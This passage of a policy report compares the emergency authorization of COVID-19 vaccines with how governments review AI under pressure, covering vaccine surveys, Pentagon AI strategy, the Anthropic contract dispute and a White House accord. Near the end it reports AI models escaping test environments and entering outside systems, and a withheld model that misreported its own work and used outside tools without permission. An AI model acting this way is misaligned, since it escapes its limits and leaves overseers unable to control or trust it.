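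By this reasoning the programme was too small. Athey and colleagues estimate that it spent $18 billion on six vaccines. Based on their model, they recommended spending more than three times as much on 27. Funding that many candidates can be worthwhile even if most fail. The fifteenth candidate in the model's ranking raised the chance of at least one success by only half a percentage point, but if an early success is worth $1 trillion to a country, that increase is worth $5 billion.

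The recommendation is less convincing as a practical plan for 2020. The economists acknowledge that when materials are scarce, countries that order more capacity may only compete for the same supplies. With just six vaccines in the programme, American priority orders were already crowding out other medicines, and a larger programme would have had to use more factories like Emergent's. The economists also assume in their model that the pandemic ends once 70 percent of people are vaccinated, which later variants disproved.

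Even so, the finding that the vaccines were worth their cost holds under very pessimistic assumptions. Benjamin and colleagues estimated that developing and delivering them worldwide cost $79.4 billion up to the end of the vaccines' first year. They valued the benefits at $64.3 trillion based on estimates of what people would pay to reduce their risk of death, and at $6.43 trillion based on what health systems typically spend to gain a year of healthy life.

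Both values rely on Watson's estimate of deaths averted. Benjamin's team estimated that the vaccines saved 353 million years of life, while Ioannidis's team estimated 14.8 million. Reducing the lower value in the same proportion leaves about $270 billion, more than three times the cost, although doses given after 2021 would raise that cost. The dispute over lives saved therefore matters much more for deciding who should be vaccinated than for judging whether the investment was worthwhile.

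### The case for infecting volunteers

Some people argued in 2020 that researchers could test the vaccines faster with human challenge trials, in which they deliberately expose vaccinated and unvaccinated people to the virus instead of waiting for volunteers to catch it. The bioethicist Nir Eyal and the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed this for COVID-19 in March 2020, and thousands of people later offered to take part.

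Such a trial can be small and could give a clear answer in weeks. If researchers exposed 50 vaccinated and 50 unvaccinated people, and about 25 of the unvaccinated became infected, they would expect only one or two infections in the vaccinated group if the vaccine was 95 percent effective. The risk to young, healthy volunteers would also be low. If infection killed 1 in 10,000 of them, a trial that infected 100 people would have about a 1 percent chance of causing a death. Supporters pointed out that society lets people take greater risks for others, such as donating a kidney.

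Opponents replied that doctors had no reliable treatment for a volunteer who became seriously ill, and that nobody yet knew the long-term effects of infection. A result in healthy 25-year-olds might not apply to 80-year-olds, who most needed protection. Researchers would also have had to produce a suitable strain of the virus and find a dose that infected people without making them very ill. A British team exposed the first volunteers in such a study in March 2021, three months after vaccination began. About half of the 36 young volunteers became infected, and none fell seriously ill. Supporters can fairly answer that the preparations could have started a year earlier.

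A challenge trial probably would not have brought the first vaccines forward by much. It would have had too few volunteers to reveal any but common harms, so the FDA would still have wanted its two months of safety data on thousands of people. An earlier efficacy result might have let the agency judge safety on the first few thousand phase 3 volunteers, perhaps by early November, which would have saved two or three weeks. Saving more time would have required officials to accept a shorter follow-up and factories to produce doses sooner. Challenge trials would have been more useful during a lull in infections, when few phase 3 volunteers would have caught the virus.

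### What came from money and what from review

None of these models measures how much time the government saved. Alex Tabarrok, one of Castillo's co-authors, estimated in Marginal Revolution's *Market Design to Accelerate Vaccine Supply* (2021) that advance orders by governments were worth $2.4 trillion if they had raised the world's vaccine capacity from 2 billion to 3 billion courses. Nobody knows whether they did, because Pfizer might have expanded without its American order, though Moderna would have struggled without public funds. Tabarrok was also not neutral, since his group had urged governments to make such purchases.

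The value of the lower threshold is slightly easier to estimate. Waiting for the six months of follow-up normal for a full licence would have delayed authorization by four months. Starting the campaign in the table four months later gives about 94,000 additional deaths by the end of June 2021. This is an upper estimate for that period, because doses stored during the delay would have made the eventual campaign much faster, and people would probably have changed their behaviour as deaths rose.

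The calculation also assumes that the United States would have waited. If the FDA had asked for six months of data, it would have had to defend that decision while Britain was using the same vaccine and thousands of Americans were dying each day. The White House might have overruled the agency, or the agency might have made an exception for nursing homes. Epidemiological models take the date and pace of vaccination as inputs, so they cannot predict these choices.

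They also cannot predict how many people would have accepted a vaccine that the FDA released sooner. If a hastier authorization had deterred one in ten of the people who were vaccinated, spread evenly across age groups, about 9,500 more Americans would have died by the end of June, by the method used in the table. That is fewer than the 13,000 to 44,000 deaths from a month's delay, but the additional deaths would have continued into the next wave that summer, because people who had lost trust in the vaccine would have remained unprotected.

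## Surveys: how emergency authorization affected public acceptance

Krause and Gruber of the FDA argued in October 2020 that a hasty authorization could reduce public confidence in vaccines. By then, pollsters had recorded a steep fall in Americans' willingness to accept a COVID-19 vaccine. The speed of development, the emergency label, or distrust of the politicians promising a vaccine may have put people off, and most polls cannot separate these causes.

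### Willingness during 2020

Pew Research Center's *U.S. Public Now Divided Over Whether To Get COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020) compared two surveys of more than 10,000 adults each. In early May, 72 percent said they would definitely or probably get a vaccine if one were available that day. In the second survey, on 8–13 September, only 51 percent said so, and 78 percent worried more that approval would move too fast, while 20 percent worried more that it would move too slowly. The nine companies published their pledge on 8 September, so it had little time to affect the responses.

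KFF, a health policy research organisation, found in a telephone poll at the start of September 2020 that 62 percent of adults worried the Trump administration would pressure the FDA into approving a vaccine without making sure it was safe and effective (*Poll*, 2020). If the agency approved a free vaccine before the election, 42 percent said they would want it and 54 percent said they would not.

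Gallup asked people several times during the year whether they would take an FDA-approved vaccine. In July, 66 percent said they would, and that share changed in later polls.

| Survey, 2020 | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | At least 60% | 78% | 37% |
| 14–27 September | 50% | 53% | 49% |
| 19 October–1 November | 58% | 69% | 49% |
| 16–29 November | 63% | 75% | 50% |

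Willingness to be vaccinated fell in September almost entirely among Democrats and independents. Republicans heard the same news about the vaccines' speed, but their willingness rose 12 points in a month. That rise may be partly sampling error, but it is hard to reconcile with a general dislike of haste. Trump was then suggesting that a vaccine could arrive before the election, and Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate for vice president, said she would not take one on his advice alone. AstraZeneca had also paused its trial after a volunteer fell ill, which could have worried people regardless of party.

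Concern about political pressure did not always lead to refusal, however. In KFF's poll, 85 percent of Democrats worried about pressure on the FDA, yet half of them would have taken a vaccine approved before the election. Only 35 percent of Republicans were worried, but 60 percent would have refused the vaccine, so many of them evidently had other reasons.

The percentages depend heavily on how the question is worded. Langer Research's *SEAN COVID 19 Survey Summary* (2020) collected polls from September 2020 in which 64 percent of Americans were likely to take a "safe and effective" vaccine, 49 percent would take "a vaccine", and 39 percent were likely to take a "first-generation" vaccine as soon as it came out. All three figures had dropped by 8 to 11 points since earlier polls, so the decline is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

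In late October, Gallup found that 37 percent of those who would refuse a vaccine gave the rushed timeline as their main reason, which is about 16 percent of all adults. Among unwilling Democrats, it was 54 percent. Yet willingness had started to recover before Pfizer announced its results on 9 November, and the authorizations themselves made almost no difference. Willingness was 65 percent between mid-December and early January, which Gallup (2021) called essentially unchanged from November.

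Some scientists had helped damage the reputation of emergency authorization. The policy history *COVID-19 vaccines* reports that Peter Hotez, a vaccine developer at Baylor College of Medicine, described the EUA in September 2020 as a "substandard or lesser review". Ashish Jha, who later coordinated the White House's COVID-19 response, objected that vaccines needed a higher standard than treatments, and the FDA set one that October. Such warnings may have helped keep the standard high, but people who heard only the warnings had less reason to trust the vaccines that met it.

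### Experiments on the label

*Factors Associated With US Adults' Likelihood of Accepting COVID-19 Vaccination* (Kreps, Prasad and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that isolated the effect of authorization status on acceptance. On 9 July 2020, 1,971 adults each saw five pairs of hypothetical vaccines and chose one or neither from each pair. The vaccines varied randomly in seven features, including efficacy, side effects, country of origin and whether the FDA had fully approved them or issued an emergency use authorization (EUA). Because the features varied independently, the average difference in acceptance between EUA and fully approved vaccines reflects authorization status alone.

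*Public attitudes toward COVID-19 vaccination* (Kreps, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar experiment, run on 29–30 October 2020. In it, 1,096 adults saw seven vaccines, one at a time, and said whether they would take each.

| Change in the description | July, effect in points | October, effect in points |
|---|---|---|
| EUA instead of full approval | −3 | −7 |
| 90% efficacy instead of 50% | +16 | +20 |
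| Severe side effects in 1 in 1,000,000 instead of 1 in 10,000 | +7 | Not tested |
| Made in China instead of the United States | −13 | Not tested |
| Endorsed by the CDC instead of Trump | +9 | Not tested |
| $20 charge instead of free | Not tested | −5 |

The EUA label deterred some people in both experiments, though far fewer than low efficacy did. The effect may have grown between July and October because of the autumn's politics, but the experiments also differed in design. Only the July descriptions named an endorser, so some October participants may have taken "emergency" as a hint that the White House had interfered. The July experiment also defined an EUA by the statute's minimum standard, which was well below the one the vaccines met in December.

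In October the label's effect was largest, at 11 points, among people who considered vaccines in general extremely safe. It had little effect on those who believed the largest number of false claims about COVID-19 treatments. An emergency authorization therefore seems to deter people who care about the normal procedure, and they might be fairly easy to win back.

*Endorsements vs. information* reports an experiment from October 2020 that tested the effect of politics more directly. About two-thirds of participants who read no endorsement intended to get a vaccine. An endorsement by Trump lowered intent by 9 points, while one by Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease scientist, raised it by 5.5. When participants saw both, Fauci's endorsement cancelled the negative effect of Trump's. Who endorsed a vaccine thus mattered at least as much as its legal status.

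Even the larger label effect would have done modest harm compared with the benefit of speed. Participants in the October experiment accepted 58 percent of the vaccines overall, so a 7-point loss means roughly one in nine of those who would have accepted a fully approved vaccine refused one with an EUA. If one in nine vaccinated Americans had instead gone unvaccinated, about 10,500 more people would have died by the end of June 2021, compared with up to 94,000 if the country had waited four months for a full licence.

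Outside experiments, most people also did not know the vaccines' regulatory status. In June 2021, when every COVID-19 vaccine in the United States still had only an EUA, KFF (2021) found that 32 percent of adults knew this, 21 percent thought the vaccines already had full approval, and 45 percent were unsure.

### Uptake after full approval

In KFF's June 2021 survey, 31 percent of unvaccinated adults, or about 11 percent of all adults, said that full approval of one of the vaccines would make them more likely to get vaccinated. The FDA fully approved the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 23 August 2021, which made it possible to test those answers.

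Vandersteen Bailey and Wilson (2022), in *Vaccine Uptake in the US After Full Food and Drug Administration Approval*, compared the doses given after full approval on 23 August with a forecast based on the earlier American trend and on vaccinations in Britain. They ended the comparison on 9 September, when President Biden announced new vaccine mandates. Total doses were 36 percent above the forecast (95 percent interval, 17 to 53). But first doses, the best measure of whether approval persuaded anyone new, were 16 percent below the forecast (6.2 million instead of 7.4 million). Doses that completed a course were 77 percent above it (6.1 million instead of 3.4 million).

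The study gives no good evidence that approval persuaded unvaccinated people to get a first dose, though a small effect is possible. Approval seems unlikely to have mainly persuaded people who had already taken one dose. Second doses are due three or four weeks after the first, so many of those given in late August followed from first doses taken around the start of the month, when the Delta variant was spreading. The forecast of 3.4 million completed courses looks too low beside 7.4 million first doses. The estimated fall in first doses is also uncertain because it assumes that a short upward trend would have continued for two more weeks.

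Surveys from September 2021 suggest that full approval helped a little. Gallup's *More in U.S. Vaccinated After Delta Surge, FDA Decision* (2021) found that the share of adults refusing mainly because they were waiting for full approval or proof of safety fell from 5 percent in August to 1 percent. Total refusals fell only from 23 to 20 percent, so some of these people may have found another reason to refuse. The share of adults with at least one dose rose from 69 to 75 percent, and Gallup later reported that it stayed there for two months.

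When KFF asked people vaccinated since June why they had done it, 39 percent named the rise in Delta cases as a major reason, 35 percent named activities that required vaccination, and only 15 percent named full approval. Two percent called full approval their main reason. The two approval figures are too low because KFF asked only people vaccinated in August or September about approval but calculated the percentages from everyone vaccinated since June. If half the group was vaccinated in those two months, the true figures would be 30 and 4 percent, and full approval would still rarely have been the main reason.

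Surveys of people's intentions can overestimate or underestimate how many will get vaccinated. In Israel, about 75 percent of people had said they would accept a vaccine, but the first wave of vaccination stalled at around 42 percent, as Kreps and colleagues note. *High and Rapid Uptake of COVID-19 Vaccine Among Chicago Women* describes the opposite pattern among women who had or were at risk of HIV. Many of them at first did not intend to get vaccinated, yet 86 percent eventually completed a course. Polls and experiments are better at showing that a label makes people hesitate than at predicting how many will refuse.

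Later vaccination rates among Democrats and Republicans also suggest that fear of haste can pass. Democrats had been the most worried about a rushed vaccine in 2020, but by September 2021, under a Democratic president, 92 percent of them had received at least one dose, compared with 56 percent of Republicans. Emergency status did not prevent high uptake in Britain, which had also used a temporary authorization and had granted it earlier than the United States. Almost nine in ten people there aged 16 or over had received a first dose by the end of August 2021. The United States may therefore be a poor guide to how people in less divided countries would react to a hurried decision.

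Vaccination rates measure acceptance only because people could usually refuse the vaccine. If a government rushed an AI system into use at a hospital or benefits office, the people affected might not be able to refuse it, and they would have to express their distrust through complaints, lawsuits or votes.

### Emergency status and mandates

The emergency label probably mattered more to employers and officials than to individuals. Section 564 requires that recipients be told they may refuse a product authorized for emergency use, and opponents argued that this ruled out vaccine mandates. A federal judge in Texas rejected that argument in June 2021, in a lawsuit by employees of the Houston Methodist hospital system. The Justice Department's lawyers concluded in July that the section requires officials to inform people but does not stop an employer or university from mandating the vaccine.

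Some organisations indicated that they would wait for full approval before requiring vaccination, according to FDLI. The Pentagon made vaccination compulsory for troops on 24 August, the day after the FDA approved Pfizer's vaccine, and limited the order to fully approved vaccines. Biden's mandates of 9 September were to cover about 100 million workers. In Gallup's surveys, the share of workers who said their employer would require vaccination rose from 19 percent in August to 29 percent in September.

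Full approval may thus have raised vaccination mainly by making compulsion easier to defend. Puerto Rico shows that mandates did not strictly need full approval. *Effectiveness estimates of three COVID-19 vaccines based on observational data* reports that vaccination there sped up again after several mandates were introduced in July and August. Whether delaying mandates elsewhere was harmful depends on one's view of compulsion. One can reasonably hold that a government that accepts less evidence than usual should leave people free to decline.

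### The revocation of 2025

On 27 August 2025 the FDA revoked the remaining EUAs for COVID-19 vaccines. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. wrote that they were "once used to justify broad mandates" (Al-Faruque, *FDA approves updated COVID vaccines with restrictions on their use*). Nearly the opposite happened in 2021, when opponents of mandates cited the vaccines' emergency status and the largest federal mandates came after Pfizer's vaccine received full approval. Kennedy was partly right, since some employers had imposed mandates before that approval, and the federal mandates also accepted vaccines that still had only an EUA. But the main federal mandates had ended by 2023, so the revocation freed hardly anyone from a mandate.

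The same day, the FDA approved updated vaccines for a narrower group, made up of everyone aged 65 or over and younger people with a condition that put them at high risk. The minimum age was 6 months for Moderna's older vaccine, 5 years for Pfizer's and 12 years for Novavax's, according to Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA approves updated COVID vaccines with restrictions on their use*. Doctors could still prescribe the vaccines to others, though insurers might not pay. STAT's *FDA issues narrower approvals for Covid boosters, revokes emergency authorizations* reported that Kennedy presented the changes as keeping promises to end mandates, keep vaccines available, demand placebo-controlled trials and end the emergency. Paul Offit, a pediatrician at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, replied that Kennedy had taken the vaccines away from healthy people, including children like those who had ended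 up in intensive care.

Three weeks earlier, on 5 August, the health department had announced that it would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. BARDA, the agency that had helped pay for Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, was funding them. Trump, who had launched Operation Warp Speed a little over five years earlier, was president again, and his administration was cutting support for the technology behind the programme's greatest success.

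These decisions are weak evidence of a public backlash against emergency authorization. Kennedy had campaigned against vaccines long before the pandemic, and he owed his position to an election fought over many other issues. He justified the cancellations by claiming that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections, not by citing the speed of the 2020 review. However, he had petitioned the FDA in May 2021 to revoke the vaccines' EUAs, and four years later he had the power to have them revoked. An EUA is much easier to withdraw than a licence. Pfizer's vaccine for children under 5 had only an EUA, so it lost its legal basis as soon as the FDA revoked that authorization over the company's objections.

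## How governments have handled AI review under pressure

Hospitals already had machine-learning tools when COVID-19 arrived, so the pandemic was an early test of how officials treat AI in a crisis. The FDA relaxed some of its software rules in the spring of 2020, while doctors relied on other tools that no regulator had examined even before the pandemic. Since then, the most direct pressure on AI review has come from the American military. It issued an order at the start of 2026 to remove obstacles to AI, and by March it was in court with one of its main suppliers.

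### Medical software in the pandemic

The FDA regulates some software as a medical device. Before selling a moderate-risk device, a company must usually show the agency that the device is about as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. In April 2020 the FDA announced that it would not object if companies skipped this step for certain computerised therapy programs for conditions such as depression or insomnia. Many patients could no longer see a therapist in person, and the agency considered these programs low-risk. Under a separate policy, makers of scanners and image-analysis software that the FDA had already cleared could adapt them for the pandemic without a new application. Both policies excluded products that created an "undue risk", but companies judged for themselves whether their products created one.

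The FDA still reviewed some software that predicts which patients will become critically ill. In mid-2020 it issued an EUA for CLEWICU, which makes such predictions in intensive care units, and in early 2021 it cleared the product through the ordinary process.

On 15 January 2021, five days before President Trump left office, the health department proposed making the temporary exemptions from FDA review permanent for 83 types of moderate-risk device, including AI software that looks for signs of disease in scans. Its main argument was that the FDA had received few or no reports of harm from these devices. That is weak evidence that the software is safe, because patients will rarely learn that a program was involved in missing their tumour. The Biden administration withdrew the proposal in April.

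### Epic's deterioration index

Epic Systems sells electronic health records to many American hospitals. Its software includes a deterioration index, a score from 0 to 100 that uses vital signs, laboratory results and nurses' observations to estimate how likely a patient is to get much worse. Epic had developed the index before the pandemic, on patients with other illnesses. More than 100 hospitals had installed it, and in the spring of 2020 doctors began using it for COVID-19 patients before independent researchers had published a test of how well it worked for those patients.

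Singh, Valley and colleagues (2021), at the University of Michigan, later tested the index on 392 COVID-19 hospital stays. In 103 of these, the patient deteriorated, meaning that they died or needed intensive care or a ventilator. A patient who deteriorated had a higher score than one who did not in 79 percent of comparisons, against 50 percent by chance. At one high threshold, the index flagged about 55 patients, of whom about 41 deteriorated, typically a day later. It missed the other 62 who deteriorated. A high score was therefore a useful warning, but a doctor who took a lower score as reassurance would have overlooked most of the patients in danger.

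The hospitals did not need an emergency exemption to use the index. In 2016 Congress had excluded some software that advises clinicians from the definition of a medical device, and the FDA did not settle how it would interpret that exclusion until 2022. Hospitals had also adopted Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before the pandemic. Michigan researchers tested that tool and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. The gap in review existed before the pandemic made doctors more eager for such scores.

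### Hundreds of prediction models

Researchers also built new models quickly. Laure Wynants and colleagues reviewed them in the *BMJ*, updating the review as more appeared. By early 2021 they had examined 232 models and found two promising enough to recommend for further testing. Their last update covered 606 models that predict how the disease will progress, counting separate tests of the same model. They rated 29 of these, or 5 percent, at low risk of bias.

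The most common fault was too few patients. A model with many variables can fit a small group's records by chance and then fail on the next group. Accuracy tended to drop even in the better studies. On the scale on which Epic's index scored 79 percent, models scored 77 to 93 percent in the studies that introduced them and 56 to 78 percent when researchers tried them on new patients.

Michael Roberts and colleagues (2021), writing in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, reviewed models that detect COVID-19 or predict its course from chest scans. They found 2,212 papers from the first nine months of 2020, examined the 62 that passed their quality checks, and judged none of the models ready for clinical use. Some researchers had unknowingly taken their comparison images from small children, so a model could score well by telling children from adults.

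Both reviews cover published models, most of which hospitals never used, and many commercial tools never appeared in a journal. The reviews therefore cannot show what share of the tools in use were bad, but they do show how unreliable developers' own early results were.

Britain managed to have a predictive model independently checked during the same emergency. Researchers at Oxford University built QCovid, which estimates a person's risk of dying of COVID-19 from medical records. The Office for National Statistics tested it on separate data, and in February 2021 the government used it to add as many as 1.7 million people in England to the list of those it advised to stay at home. The office could test the model that quickly because it already held linked health and death records for much of the population.

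### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

The Department of War (2026), as the administration has called the Department of Defense since September 2025, adopted a new AI strategy on 9 January. In a memorandum, Secretary Pete Hegseth told military leaders to treat questions of risk "as if we were at war". He listed testing, evaluation and certification among the "blockers" they must eliminate, along with slow hiring, slow contracting and the security approvals for running software on military networks. He also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that he called such barriers "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences" in a speech about the strategy.

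Part of this resembles the better side of Operation Warp Speed. For example, one measure has offices accept a security approval that another office has already granted, which saves time without losing a check. But the vaccine programme's leaders tried to separate delays they could safely remove from those that produced evidence, whereas Hegseth put hiring paperwork and weapons testing on the same list and gave one board power over both.

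The memorandum's most quoted line is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". If Hegseth meant "alignment" as AI researchers use it, for how well a system's behaviour matches what people want, he was telling the military to accept less reliable models. He may instead have meant agreement among the department's many offices, since the passage is about speed and doesn't otherwise mention how models behave. Either way, he generalised about risks that depend on the system. Delay and failure would each do very different amounts of harm with a translation tool than with a missile defence system.

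Hegseth also wanted the newest commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. Thirty days may be enough if testers get access before the release, as they do under some of the voluntary agreements. It is probably too short if they start on release day and have to check the model for classified networks and unfamiliar tasks. Officials must report monthly on how fast the leading projects deploy AI, and future funding depends mainly on how much people use the systems and how much the systems help. The memorandum requires no comparable count of errors or accidents.

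The board cannot waive laws. Courtney's Naval Postgraduate School paper, *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, points out that the 2026 defence authorization act sets binding requirements for AI, including cybersecurity frameworks and teams to assess models. The directive on autonomous weapons is department policy, not a statute, so the board could in principle waive it, although Hegseth did not mention the directive. He did not require the board to publish its waivers, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has waived safety tests or only hiring paperwork.

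Hegseth justified the strategy's "wartime approach" by a technological race that he expected to last for the foreseeable future, not by a sudden emergency. Section 564 ties the FDA's emergency powers to a declaration that ends when the circumstances behind it end, whereas a technological race has no comparable endpoint.

### The dispute over limits on Claude

The strategy also required "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services within 180 days, so that no supplier's policy could limit how the military used a model. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, refused to accept this requirement in full.

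Until then the two sides had worked together closely. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, officials asked the company to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued partly from the company's testing, telling officials that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause.

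Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the department would either designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Officials had used that act in 2020 to get vaccine makers their materials sooner, whereas Hegseth threatened to use it to override a supplier's judgement of what its product could safely do.

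Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The department then issued two designations under different laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
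| Law behind the designation | A military procurement statute | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What Anthropic challenged | The designation, the order to all agencies and a ban on contractors' dealings with the company | The exclusion of Claude from the department's systems and its contractors' work on them |
| Result | Mostly for Anthropic | For the government, by 2 to 1 |
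| The government's motive, as the judges saw it | Punishing a critic | Refusal of an essential contract term |

The judges disagreed about whether Claude's restrictions created a security risk. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority relied on the fact that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks and that Claude had refused requests from government users more than once. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a current military operation overseas. The majority thought the department could reasonably worry that the model would not perform when needed. The California judge found that one well-known refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude. In the version for national security work, the two limits existed only in the contract,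 and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

The California judge also noted that officials had proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security only days before they called it a threat. The department wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months while phasing it out.

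The fighting abroad also affected the litigation. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. The judges weighed one company's financial losses against judicial control over how the department obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Courts may be just as reluctant to intervene in a future crisis, when a company is most likely to need their help.

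On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. As long as both decisions stand, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but it cannot lawfully forbid those contractors to deal with Anthropic on anything else.

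The department had a reasonable argument about who should decide. Commanders need to know that a tool will work and that its supplier won't dispute the contract during an operation. Voters can remove a government that uses AI badly, but they have no such power over a company. The department could have acted on this argument by buying from another supplier, as the California judge said it was free to do. The wider penalties went much further, and other suppliers could see what might happen to them if they refused.

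### The White House accord of September 2026

For civilian AI, the administration has mostly relied on promises. On 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft, which lets the testing centre at NIST examine its models, did not sign.

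The companies agreed to four layers of control over their most capable models. Each company monitors what a model can do and how it behaves during training and use, and makes sure the model does not break into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor checks them again. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

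The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and none of its measures are legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", while Amodei described the accord as only "a start". The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

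The vaccine makers' pledge of September 2020 was also voluntary, but it made any application depend on the result of a large trial, which the FDA then judged. The AI companies promised to have controls and audits but did not agree on a test result that would stop a release. An auditor could find that a company's controls work as designed even if the company set its limits too low.

Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the administration had launched a Super Intelligence Force by 8 October to put the accord into practice. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. American stockbrokers have such a body, which can fine them or expel them from the business. Its authority comes from a law that requires most of them to join and from a federal agency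 that supervises it. Without a similar law, an AI company could leave when the rules became inconvenient.

### Decisions to be more careful

Some of the pressure in 2026 was for more review. Over the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that their models had escaped test environments or entered other organisations' systems. Anthropic alone reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test and entered outside systems without permission. The administration finalised its voluntary hacking tests around the same time, and the September accord includes a specific commitment on such intrusions. Officials asked for more checks when AI itself was the danger but did not make them compulsory.

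Members of Congress have proposed requiring federal review of the most powerful AI models before release. In December 2024 Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced a bill to create an office for this review, but it lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of the most advanced models to put them through a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. Congress has not passed it. Such a law would give the United States the binding review it lacks, but would also raise the question of who could suspend that review in an emergency.

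The clearest act of restraint came from a company, OpenAI. On 28 September, the day before the accord, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. It said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI gave up a real improvement by withholding the model, which was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult work without help.

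No law or official required OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff called the cancellation a rare case of a major developer dropping a release for safety reasons. OpenAI also gave up less than it might have, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two related models the week before, as Gangwar (2026) noted in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. The company's record is also mixed. Basu cites a *New York Times* report, published the day after the cancellation, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

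### Pressure on companies' own rules

In a crisis, an American president who wanted the public to have a new AI model sooner would have almost nothing to waive. The most important safety standard is the developer's own, so officials who want it lowered have to persuade or threaten the developer. They can offer or withdraw large contracts, and in February 2026 they showed they were willing to go further. The military, however, has binding rules for its own systems, and the Defense Department created a board to waive those rules before any particular emergency required it.

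One dispute is limited evidence of how officials would behave in general. The Trump administration already regarded Anthropic as a political opponent, and the two sides were arguing about how to use a model already in service, not about when to release a new one. In a pandemic, developers might also be eager to help without being threatened.

Companies are more likely to keep their standards under pressure if they hold to them together. The vaccine makers did so in 2020, with the FDA's staff on the same side. In 2026 Hegseth could tell Anthropic that its competitors had raised no such objections. Some employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court, but only in a personal capacity.

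Pressure on a company is also harder to see than an EUA, which the FDA must publish with its reasons. The public knows the details of the February ultimatum largely because Anthropic refused and then sued, which put the emails and accounts of the meeting into court records. A developer that agreed to shorten its tests after a call from the White House would have little reason to tell anyone, so the known cases probably overstate how often companies resist.

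If a war had broken out in late September, officials might have wanted GPT-6.1 Astra because it could finish long tasks without human help. OpenAI could have lawfully supplied it the same day. But the company had held the model back because it tended to act without permission, and that tendency would have been most dangerous in a military network or a hospital system where people were too busy to check what the model was doing.

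## Proposals and predictions: what governments would do with AI in a crisis

Several writers have proposed government crash programmes for AI, some modelled on Operation Warp Speed. One group wants more capable AI sooner, and another wants faster oversight or safety research. Policy researchers have begun to ask whether governments would loosen or tighten AI rules in an emergency, and they disagree.

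### A Warp Speed for building AI

In *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025), the economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye argued for building AI faster. He wanted an AI system that could do machine-learning research by itself and compress ten years of progress into one. The government would define the goal and the tests for reaching it, fund a few ambitious projects in public laboratories and start-ups, coordinate computing power, and protect the work from foreign spies. He was "certain" that, with the right coordination, the effort would succeed within a year.

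Laye chose this model partly because a larger one looked unrealistic. He cites a workshop at which six professional forecasters and five policy experts discussed the government's role in AI. They doubted that the government could run AI development as it had run the Manhattan Project, because the talent now works for private companies.

Laye borrows the vaccine programme's coordination of private companies and its funding of several projects at once, but leaves out the independent regulator. In 2020 the FDA judged the vaccines separately from the programme, whereas in Laye's plan the government would sponsor the work, set the tests and manage what the public learned. The tests would also measure the system's capability rather than its safety.

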